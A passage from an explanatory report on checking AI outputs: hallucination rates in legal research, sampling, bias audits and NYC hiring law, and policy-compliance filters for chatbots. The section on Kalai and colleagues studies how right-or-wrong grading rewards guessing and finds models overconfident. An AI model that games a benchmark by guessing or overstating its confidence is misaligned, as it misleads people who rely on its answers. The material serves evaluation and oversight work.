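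Long answers contain more false statements. In tests by Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search performed best, with an average hallucination rate of about 30%, compared with 60% without search. The models tested date from late 2025. The researchers deliberately chose hard questions because models with web search had already scored close to the maximum on simpler tests. On the academic questions, even with search, 7.0% of Opus 4.5's claims had a faulty reference and 29.5% were not supported by the sources cited. A reviewer who only confirms that each source exists would miss most of these errors.

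Counting errors per answer instead of per item can reverse a ranking of models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommended software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest rate per answer (2.15%), mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests.

### Legal research

Lawyers have good reason to want accuracy figures for AI tools, since some have filed AI-generated citations to cases that do not exist. The best-known study, *Hallucination-Free* (Magesh et al., 2025), tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution about these rates because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products.

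Fan and colleagues took most of their legal questions from the earlier study by Magesh and colleagues and added others from past bar exams. Opus 4.5 with web search hallucinated on 33.0% of its claims. For GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode, the rate was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it. These rates can't be compared directly with the similar ones in the earlier study, because Fan and colleagues counted individual claims instead of queries and tested general-purpose models instead of specialised legal products.

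*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites evidence that the rate of invented citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 invented them more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. The large gains on AA-Omniscience suggest that legal error rates have also fallen, although a model that recalls facts better does not necessarily use legal cases better.

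Some newer tests grade whole pieces of legal work. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* has 120 private tasks, and three judges grade each result. A memo that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. This is closer to how a court or client would treat the memo than scoring it by the percentage of its sentences that are true.

An error rate is also easier to interpret beside the rate for people doing the same work. *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (LawNext, 2025) reported a test in which AI systems did legal research at least as accurately as lawyers. If a lawyer working alone is no more accurate than the tool, she can't improve its answers just by replacing them with her own. She has to be better at recognising its mistakes than at avoiding her own. That is plausible when the tool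 invents a case, which she can look up in a minute, but less so when it subtly misreads a real one.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that common tests help hallucinations persist. Their explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. A model can learn spelling because it follows regular patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from her name. They show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the data contain no errors.

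Developers could train a model to answer "I don't know", but they choose models and methods partly by benchmark scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for that answer and one gave partial credit.

Suppose a model is 30% confident of an answer. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess earns 0.3 points on average, and guessing scores better than not answering however unsure the model is. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a guess earns 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points on average, so the model should not answer.

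If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, a guess made with confidence *p* has an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). A penalty of 1 makes guessing worthwhile above 50% confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it.

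*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of the questions, but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%. A leaderboard that counted only right answers would therefore rank the more cautious version lower. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the cautious version scored higher, 0.52 to 0.43.

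Without this precaution, all four models scored below zero when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9. They would have done better by answering nothing, so they were badly overconfident.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary grading makes a safer system look worse. It cannot show how much hallucination such grading causes, because measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that abstains properly when told the penalty for errors may still guess in everyday use.

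### How abstaining changes what reaches a person

Suppose the benefits model skips the 1,000 claims for which its confidence is lowest, and that these would have included 250 of the month's 400 wrong drafts. Caseworkers decide those claims from scratch. The remaining 9,000 drafts contain 150 errors, so the error rate among drafts falls from 4% to 1.7%. The remaining errors are in drafts for which the model's confidence was higher, and caseworkers may be less likely to notice them because they are rarer.

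Abstaining also adds to staff time. At an hour each, 1,000 claims without drafts would take 1,000 hours, while reviewing drafts of them at Nevada's pace would take about 170 to 500. A manager who judges the tool by the number of drafts it completes might therefore set it to answer everything. Reviewers would then get the 250 wrong drafts again, which would look like all the others.

The benefit depends on whether a model is unsure in the cases it would get wrong. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models tended to abstain on the invented items but struggled with the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave enough of a trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile. A model that handles benefit claims might likewise decline a claim for a benefit that does not exist but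 guess at how a rarely used exception applies.

### What a sample can prove

A random sample can also put an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose the office checks 300 letters and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the probability of finding none would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%, and it would be lower at any higher error rate. The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. When a sample contains no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good estimate of this limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 letters without an error.

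If 12 of the 300 letters were wrong, the best estimate of the error rate would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 6.9%. One sample of this size could not show whether the rate had risen from 4% to 6%.

These calculations assume that the checker recognises every error. If she notices only half of them, a sample of 300 in which she finds no errors is consistent with an error rate of almost 2%. The result applies only to cases like those in the sample, and it is less precise for smaller groups within the sample. If a fifth of claimants write in a second language, about 60 of the 300 letters would be theirs, and finding no errors in those 60 would show only that the group's error rate was below about 5%.

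## Testing outputs for bias

To test a model for bias, an office compares the model's outputs or errors across groups of people. The office needs to know which group each person belongs to. It also has to decide what to compare, because a model can look fair on one comparison and unfair on another.

### Selection rates, error rates and precision

The simplest comparison is how often each group gets the favourable outcome. If an employer's software passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women on to an interview, the selection rates are 30% and 21%. The selection-rate ratio, also called the impact ratio, divides a group's rate by that of the most-selected group:

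21% ÷ 30% = 0.70

Under the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treated a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The rule comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, voted to rescind in December 2026. It was never the legal test for discrimination, and the EEOC itself called it "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025).

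The ratio does not account for sample size. If three of ten men and two of ten women pass, it is 0.67, but if one more woman passed, it would be 1. It also depends on which outcome the tester counts. If the benefits model grants 98% of one group's claims and 92% of another's, the ratio is 0.94, which looks nearly equal, but the model refuses the second group four times as often. The ratio also does not show who was qualified.

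The other two measures require correct answers for each case. For a model that flags people, testers calculate two error rates in each group:

- false-positive rate = people wrongly flagged ÷ everyone who should not be flagged
- false-negative rate = people missed ÷ everyone who should be flagged

Error rates are equal if both figures match across the groups. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If it is equal across groups, a flag is equally likely to be right whichever group the person belongs to.

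### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the benefits office has a second model, which flags claimants who may have undeclared income so that staff can investigate. It checks 1,000 claimants from each of two groups. In both groups, it flags 75% of the people who have undeclared income, and 75% of its flags are correct.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants with undeclared income | 200 | 400 |
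| Correctly flagged | 150 | 300 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 100 |
| Claimants with nothing to declare | 800 | 600 |
| False-positive rate | 6.25% | 16.7% |

An honest claimant in group B is more than two and a half times as likely to face an investigation as one in group A, even though precision and the false-negative rate are the same for both groups.

The cause is the base rate, *p*, the share of a group that has the property in question. In a group of *N* people, the model correctly flags *p* × (1 − FNR) × *N*, where FNR is the false-negative rate. With precision PPV, it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one, which here is one wrong flag for every three correct ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − *p*) × *N* people who should not be flagged gives the false-positive rate, FPR:

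FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) gives an equation showing that if two groups have the same precision and false-negative rate but different base rates, their false-positive rates must differ.

The office could insist on equal error rates instead. Suppose the model still finds 75% of the undeclared income in each group but wrongly flags 10% of the honest claimants in each. It then makes 80 wrong flags in group A and 60 in group B, so precision is 65% in group A and 83% in group B. An investigator who knew this would have a reason to take flags on group B more seriously, but doing so would mean treating claimants differently because of their group.

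Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give probabilities. They considered three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, people who have the property being predicted must get the same average score in every group, and so must people who don't have it. All three conditions can hold together only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The proof covers any way of assigning scores, so the office cannot avoid the conflict by giving the job back to caseworkers.

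This matters less when the base rates are closer together. If they were 20% and 22% in the example above, the false-positive rates would be 6.25% and about 7.1%, a gap that many offices could accept.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova examined the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, so ratings that were equally precise for both groups could not also match on every error rate.

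Those base rates may themselves be wrong. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, arrest records overstate that group's reoffending. A tool that is equally precise for each group when checked against those records then repeats the police's bias. The benefits office would have the same problem if its past investigators had mostly looked for undeclared income in one neighbourhood.

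Somebody therefore has to choose a measure, and the choice depends on who is harmed by which error. If a flag stops a claimant's payments, it harms honest people who are wrongly flagged, which is a strong reason to equalise false-positive rates. If a flag leads to an offer of help with the forms, the people harmed are those the model misses. Kleinberg and his colleagues explicitly decline to recommend how to settle such conflicts. Unless a manager or a legislator decides, the developer who sets up the test may end up making the choice.

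### Changing only the name

A tester without data on race or sex can write her own test cases. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with about 5,000 invented CVs. Those with names common among white Americans drew about 50% more replies than those with names common among black Americans.

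Auditors test language models for bias by taking a CV or a loan application and making copies that differ only in the name, or in another marker of the person's group, such as "he" or "she". They run each copy through the model several times, because its answers vary, and compare the average results. Nothing else in the input differs, so a consistent gap must come from the marker.

An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names and qualifications. Most of the models gave women higher scores than men with similar qualifications, and gave black men lower scores. If an employer selected everyone above a fixed score, these differences would change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points.

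An earlier audit found the opposite for women. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models that rank CVs by how closely they match a job description. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%. The two teams tested different kinds of model on different tasks, and newer models have replaced the ones they used. An employer can't assume that either result applies to its own software, so it would have to run the test on the model and instructions it uses, and repeat it after each update.

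A model can pass this kind of test and still have an impact ratio of 0.70. A model that deducts points for employment gaps will deduct the same number from Emily and from Greg, but if women in the real pool are more likely than men to have taken time out to raise children, a smaller share of women will be selected. Names can also suggest a person's age or social class as well as race, so a difference in results between two names may not be entirely due to race.

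### What a reviewer sees from one case

The benefits model makes errors in 8% of letters to claimants who write in a second language and 3% of letters to everyone else. A caseworker who reviews 800 letters a month would see about 160 for the first group, 13 of them wrong, and 640 for the others, 19 of them wrong. Even if she caught every error, she would find more of them in letters to the group the model serves better. To notice the difference in error rates, she would also have to count the correct letters and know each claimant's group, which the file may not record.

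In hiring, a model may be biased without any single score being clearly wrong. A score of 71 or 73 could be reasonable for the same CV, and the recruiter never sees what score the model would have given it under another name. She might correct or accept a biased recommendation without knowing that it is biased. If about half of all candidates pass, an analyst comparing real applicants would need roughly 5,000 from each group to distinguish a two-percentage-point gap in pass rates from chance. A recruiter reviewing 60 CVs could not detect a gap that small.

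### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. If a tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median instead of a selection rate.

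Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking it. Comparing groups at the median can also miss a disparity. If an employer interviews only the top 5% of candidates, two groups could be equal at the median but far apart in the share who reach the top 5%.

Whether a tool needs an audit depends partly on how people use its output. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), New York City's rules cover a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score equally with the interview can conclude that the law does not apply. As with the word "solely" in the GDPR, involving a person can take a system outside the rules, even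 though a recruiter cannot see what the audit's statistical test would measure.

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. The search took hundreds of hours because employers posted the documents in many different places and the city kept no public register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The small number doesn't prove that employers broke the law, since they have wide discretion over whether it covers their tools.

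In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. Among the sets of results with a low ratio, 41% had a group of non-white applicants whose rate was below four-fifths of the white rate, and the rest had no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios are probably due to chance, because seven racial categories and two sexes make fourteen groups, several of them very small.

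Missing data makes the higher ratios doubtful as well. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all *x* unknown applicants belonged to one group:

selected ÷ (applied + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

In the earlier example, 210 of 1,000 women passed. If the sex of another 200 applicants were unknown, the women's rate could be between 17.5% and 34.2%, and its ratio to the men's rate of 30% could be between 0.58 and 1.14. Under the worst-case assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.80. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

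An employer with too little data of its own may use test data in its bias audit, and 16% of the audit reports did. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to produce the applicants' scores, which would give every group about the same result regardless of how the real tool behaved. Employers may also pool their data, so a company can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants.

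The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement and in December 2025 called it "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible for the law. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies.

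Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that one test caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. They work for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the audit reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. The department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to create a process for finding violations that doesn't depend on complaints.

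Complaints are a poor way to find this kind of bias because a rejected applicant, much like a reviewer, knows about one decision and can't compare it with the others.

### The American dispute over what counts as bias

American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating somebody differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a group without a sufficient job-related reason. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), for example, the Supreme Court ruled against a company whose diploma and test requirements kept out black workers and had no demonstrated connection to the jobs. Reviewers can use a paired-input audit to look for disparate treatment and the impact ratio to look for disparate impact.

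Supporters of disparate-impact claims argue that intent is hard to prove and that a pointless requirement does the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. The argument is stronger for a model, because there may be no identifiable person's intention behind a particular score. Opponents answer that an employer who can be sued over unequal numbers has a reason to even them out by choosing people by race, which is itself discrimination. They also object to inferring bias from a gap that may reflect real differences in qualifications.

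The Trump administration has sided with opponents of disparate-impact liability. An April 2025 executive order set out to eliminate this liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), the department regards unequal results as a means "to smoke out intentional discrimination" and would require an employer to show only that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose.

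Former leaders of the federal agencies published a reply, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises. They argue that the Supreme Court has enforced the bans on both kinds of discrimination for years without finding a conflict between them. They also criticise the department for relying on an opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia that no other justice joined.

On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in its 1978 guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The same day, it voted 2–1 to stop collecting yearly figures on the race, ethnicity and sex of large companies' workers, NPR reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that companies had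 misused the figures to favour some groups and that investigators could still subpoena data when needed. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said that erasing the data would not end discrimination.

National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's opinion does not amend the Civil Rights Act, and that people can still bring private and state-law disparate-impact claims. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.70 can therefore still face a lawsuit from applicants, though the EEOC is less likely to bring one. The EEOC said that rescinding its guidelines would not affect how other agencies apply them, National Law Review reported. Local Law 144 doesn't depend on the four-fifths rule, but it defines its racial categories by reference to the federal report that the EEOC has voted to end, so the city may have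 to restate them.

The administration also uses "bias" to mean political slant in a model's output. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order cited, as an example of this slant, a model that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

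These two ideas of bias can conflict. Adjusting an image generator so that half the engineers it depicts are women corrects a bias by one standard but introduces one by the other. Whether the adjustment is appropriate depends largely on whether the user asked for a typical engineer, a real one or any engineer. Swapping names on a CV to test for bias is less contentious, because few people on either side think a model should score the same CV differently for Emily and Lakisha.

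Testers have adapted the paired method to politics. For *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests that took opposing political positions, then had a model grade whether the two answers were equally thorough and willing. This test can reveal a model that writes a full essay for one side and three hedged paragraphs for the other. It works less well when one side relies on a false claim, because a truthful model should not treat the two requests alike.

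### Sensitive data in Europe

While the EEOC is collecting less data on race and sex, the EU has given organisations more room to use sensitive data in bias tests. Orrick lists the conditions that the 2026 amendment to the AI Act places on this use. A benefits agency that wants to compare error rates by ethnicity must first consider whether less sensitive or synthetic data would be enough. If it uses the real data, it has to replace names with codes, control who has access, limit onward sharing and delete the data in good time.

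The agency still has to choose what to measure. Because the Act names no fairness metric, *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public dashboard that would show several fairness measures for each system and flag those that independent auditors have checked. For the model that flags undeclared income, the dashboard would show equal precision beside false-positive rates of 6.25% and 16.7%. The public could then see the conflict and challenge the agency's choice, but an official would still have to decide whether the gap was acceptable.

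## Checking outputs against policy

Software can check each output against policy before it reaches anyone, because a single output can break a rule, whereas bias shows up only across many cases. Someone first has to turn the written rule into a test that software can run.

### Three kinds of automatic check

The simplest check is a fixed rule about words, numbers or format, such as one that blocks letters containing a social security number. Fixed rules are quick and cheap, and staff can see exactly why one blocked a letter. They work best when the policy is numerical. *BiasMix-Finance* (2026) describes software that checks a language model's draft investment portfolio against fixed limits and, if the draft breaks one, changes it to comply.

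Word lists are a poor way to check meaning. A bank that blocks the phrase "you should buy" to keep its chatbot from recommending products would block the harmless sentence "you should buy only what you understand", but would miss the recommendation in "customers like you do well with our bond fund".

A trained classifier learns from examples of violating and compliant text. For *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) started with 3,120 documents from Chinese financial regulators. A language model extracted the prohibited conduct, and three experts reviewed the resulting categories. The researchers then generated pairs of requests with similar wording but opposite purposes, such as how to fabricate financial statements and how to identify fabricated ones. A classifier trained on such pairs can't tell them apart by the word "fabricate" alone. Developers have to update the categories and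 test cases when the regulations change.

The third kind of check is a model that reads the policy along with the output and gives a verdict, so the bank can change the check by editing the policy. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this by showing it the same content under contradictory policies, so that it could label the content correctly only by following the policy it was given. Adding detail to a policy does not necessarily change many verdicts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) found that two models kept most of their labels as the instructions grew longer, and that most changes were between related labels.

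OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger of these policy-reading models got every label right for only 46.3% of test items when it had to apply several policies at once. According to OpenAI, classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than policy-reading models, and reading a policy each time can be slow and expensive. The company therefore uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal policy-reading model examines.

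### One rule, from wording to threshold

Suppose a British bank lets a chatbot explain investments but bans it from giving personalised advice. The industry's regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has detailed rules for "personal recommendations". Its *Helping firms provide more support to customers making investment decisions* defines these as recommendations about an investment that a firm presents as suitable for the customer or bases on the customer's circumstances. According to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*, the FCA's Sheldon Mills has warned that chatbots' personal recommendations could make it harder to distinguish guidance from regulated advice.

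A ban on "inappropriate advice" would leave each reviewer to decide what is inappropriate. *Pluralistic Behavior Suite* (2025), a test of whether models follow custom rules, calls for rules that someone can check from the conversation alone, without terms such as "appropriate" or "could be construed as". The bank might therefore write that an answer breaks the rule if it recommends buying, holding or selling a particular investment and presents this as right for the customer. It then writes test cases on both sides of the line:

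| Chatbot's answer | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Our bond fund pays interest twice a year." | Compliant | States a fact |
| "Bonds usually vary less in price than shares, but I can't say which would suit you." | Compliant | Makes a general comparison |
| "As you're retiring soon, you should move your savings into our bond fund." | Violation | Recommends a product because of her circumstances |
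| "Many people who are retiring soon choose our bond fund." | Unclear | May imply that the fund suits her |

The bank has to settle the last case and add its decision to the rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues found such gaps in a policy by having a model reword it. Software labelled the same content under both versions, and people examined the items whose labels differed. They revised the policy until the two sets of labels matched closely, with an F1 score above 0.9.

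Advice can also build up over several messages. In *Between the Lines*, a study from the investment firm BlackRock, Li, Williams and colleagues (2026) had a model judge invented conversations. In short conversations that built up to explicit advice, it caught 92% of violations. When no single message amounted to advice but the conversation as a whole did, it caught 54% in short conversations and 42% in long ones. Giving the model six similar examples raised those last two figures to 83% and 84%. However, another model, rather than compliance experts, supplied the correct labels. The study also did not report false alarms, so some of the improvement may have come from flagging more conversations of every kind.

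Many filters give a score, and the bank must choose the threshold at which to block an answer. Li and colleagues used a five-point scale to generate difficult cases. A chatbot that declines to advise gets 1, one that discusses the request without suitable precautions gets 3, and one that gives clear, explicit advice gets 5. A threshold of 4 might let through the remark about people who are retiring soon, while a threshold of 3 might block it along with many harmless answers. The bank can try each threshold on its labelled cases, count the missed violations and false alarms, and confirm its choice on new cases.

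The legal boundary can also change. According to the FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review*, the regulator confirmed final rules in February 2026 for "targeted support", a service that firms need permission to offer. A bank that got permission would have to revise its rule, relabel some test cases and choose the threshold again.

### What published systems catch

Policy filters do well on some rules and poorly on others in their developers' own tests. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that CoPE caught 93% of hate speech, and 89% of its hate speech flags were correct. It caught 78% of harassment, and 69% of its harassment flags were correct. On the same harassment test, OpenAI's older GPT-4o caught only 17% of violations, though all of its flags were correct.

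Dou and colleagues report that the filter had F1 scores of 90.2% on users' questions and 85.4% on chatbots' answers, compared with 64.1% for GPT-5.1 on the answers. The paper does not give a false-positive rate. If the filter caught 85% of the violating answers and 85% of its flags were correct, it wrongly flagged about 46 of the 705 compliant answers, or 6.5%. The rate could be lower in everyday use, because the test answers were probably harder to judge than ordinary ones.

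They also tested their filter on 100 violating questions based on policy documents it had not seen. The F1 scores imply that it caught 52 of them at first and 88 after further training on material from those documents. The test included no compliant questions, so it did not measure false alarms.

When tested on harmless real-world text, different versions of the filter in *PGuard* (2026) mistakenly blocked an average of 3.7% to 5.1% of users' questions and 2.3% to 2.8% of models' responses.

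General-purpose filters can miss most violations of specialised rules. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Bloomberg tested four such filters on outputs that broke financial or general content rules. With their standard instructions, the filters caught 1% to 12% of these outputs. When the researchers added the missing categories to the instructions, the best filter caught 25%, but it also flagged 32.8% of ordinary business questions. Newer filters may do better.

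### The arithmetic of rare violations

Suppose the bank's chatbot gives a million answers and 1,000 of them break the advice rule. A filter that catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of compliant answers will correctly flag 950 answers and wrongly flag 9,990. Only 8.7% of the 10,940 flagged answers are real violations. Reviewing all the flagged answers at two minutes each takes about 365 hours.

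A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more violations. The table compares this filter with illustrative results at a higher and a lower threshold:

| Threshold | Violations caught | False-alarm rate | Flags | Share of flags that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 800 | 0.1% | 1,799 | 44.5% | 60 hours |
| Middle | 950 | 1% | 10,940 | 8.7% | 365 hours |
| Low | 990 | 5% | 50,940 | 1.9% | 1,698 hours |

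Lowering the threshold from high to middle takes about two hours of review for each extra violation caught, and lowering it from middle to low takes about 33. Those 33 hours may be worthwhile if a violation could cost a customer her savings, but probably not if the rule concerns the chatbot's tone.

Having a slower model check the flagged answers can help. If it kept 90% of the 950 real violations and dismissed 90% of the false flags, reviewers would receive 1,854 cases, including 855 real violations. That is 55 more violations than the high threshold catches, for almost the same review time. The gain would be smaller if both models tended to make the same mistakes.

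False alarms also distort estimates of how common violations are. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to prohibited content. When one item in 1,000 breaks a rule, they note, a false-alarm rate of just 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. An organisation that knows its filter's error rates can correct for them:

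true rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of violations caught − false-alarm rate)

For the bank, this gives (1.094% − 1%) ÷ (95% − 1%) = 0.1%, the correct answer. But if the real false-alarm rate were 0.9% and the bank assumed 1%, the true rate of violations would be about 0.21%, twice the bank's estimate. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 labelled compliant answers.

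### Where flagged cases go

Large online platforms often act automatically on clear cases and send less certain ones to human reviewers, according to Chakrabarti and colleagues. Frontline reviewers apply detailed written rules and have little discretion. They can pass unusual cases to specialists, but specialists have time for only a tiny fraction of all decisions.

A letter can wait in a queue for review, but a customer using a chatbot expects a reply within seconds, so the filter has to block or release the answer immediately. A reviewer sees the answer only after it has taken effect, when she can correct the record, contact the customer or improve the filter.

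The reviewer also needs to know why a case is in her queue. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes a retail bank's filter that returns a safe-or-unsafe verdict, the type of violation and a message. To review a case involving investment advice, she would also need the whole conversation. If more than nine in ten flags are false, she may become less attentive.

Li and colleagues propose sending experts the 10% of cases where the judging model is least certain. However, they found that the model was often highly confident when it wrongly judged advice spread over several messages, so the bank also needs to review a random sample of unflagged conversations.

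### When reviewers disagree

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement: mistakes in following the instructions, ambiguous policies and differences in values. Training may reduce mistakes, but a vague rule needs rewriting, and better wording cannot remove a difference in values.

Rules can also conflict. The FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to support customers in pursuing their financial objectives and to avoid causing them foreseeable harm. A reviewer may think a bank's chatbot should have warned a customer against a poor choice, but that the warning would have amounted to a personal recommendation. Unless the bank has said which rule takes priority or how to satisfy both, the reviewer has to escalate the case or guess.

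At Pinterest, experts examine prohibited items that keep appearing in the daily samples. If the cause is an ambiguous policy, they clarify it. If the item was harmless, they add it to the test cases. Organisations can also look for ambiguity before labelling starts. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 trial items to find missing rules and revised the guidelines before five people labelled each item. The remaining disagreement was concentrated in borderline cases.

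The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases that two reviewers label the same way, but this looks high whenever violations are rare. Suppose two reviewers each flag 20 of 1,000 answers as violations, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 98% of the answers, even though each disagrees with half of the other's flags.

Cohen's kappa, κ, adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

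Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.98, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9608. Kappa is therefore about 0.49, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Kappa can understate agreement, because a few disagreements lower it sharply when one label is rare. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, therefore also reports a measure that is less affected by rare labels. Its developers still withdrew the labels for whether each message was safe, because kappa was only about 0.03. Kappa was about 0.64 for the criteria used to judge the final answer in the same conversations.

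AI models given the same policy also disagree about whether an output complies with it. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three leading models judged 5,000 responses against OpenAI's written rules for its models. Agreement between pairs of models ranged from 68% to 77%, and most disagreements came from different interpretations of the rules rather than oversights.

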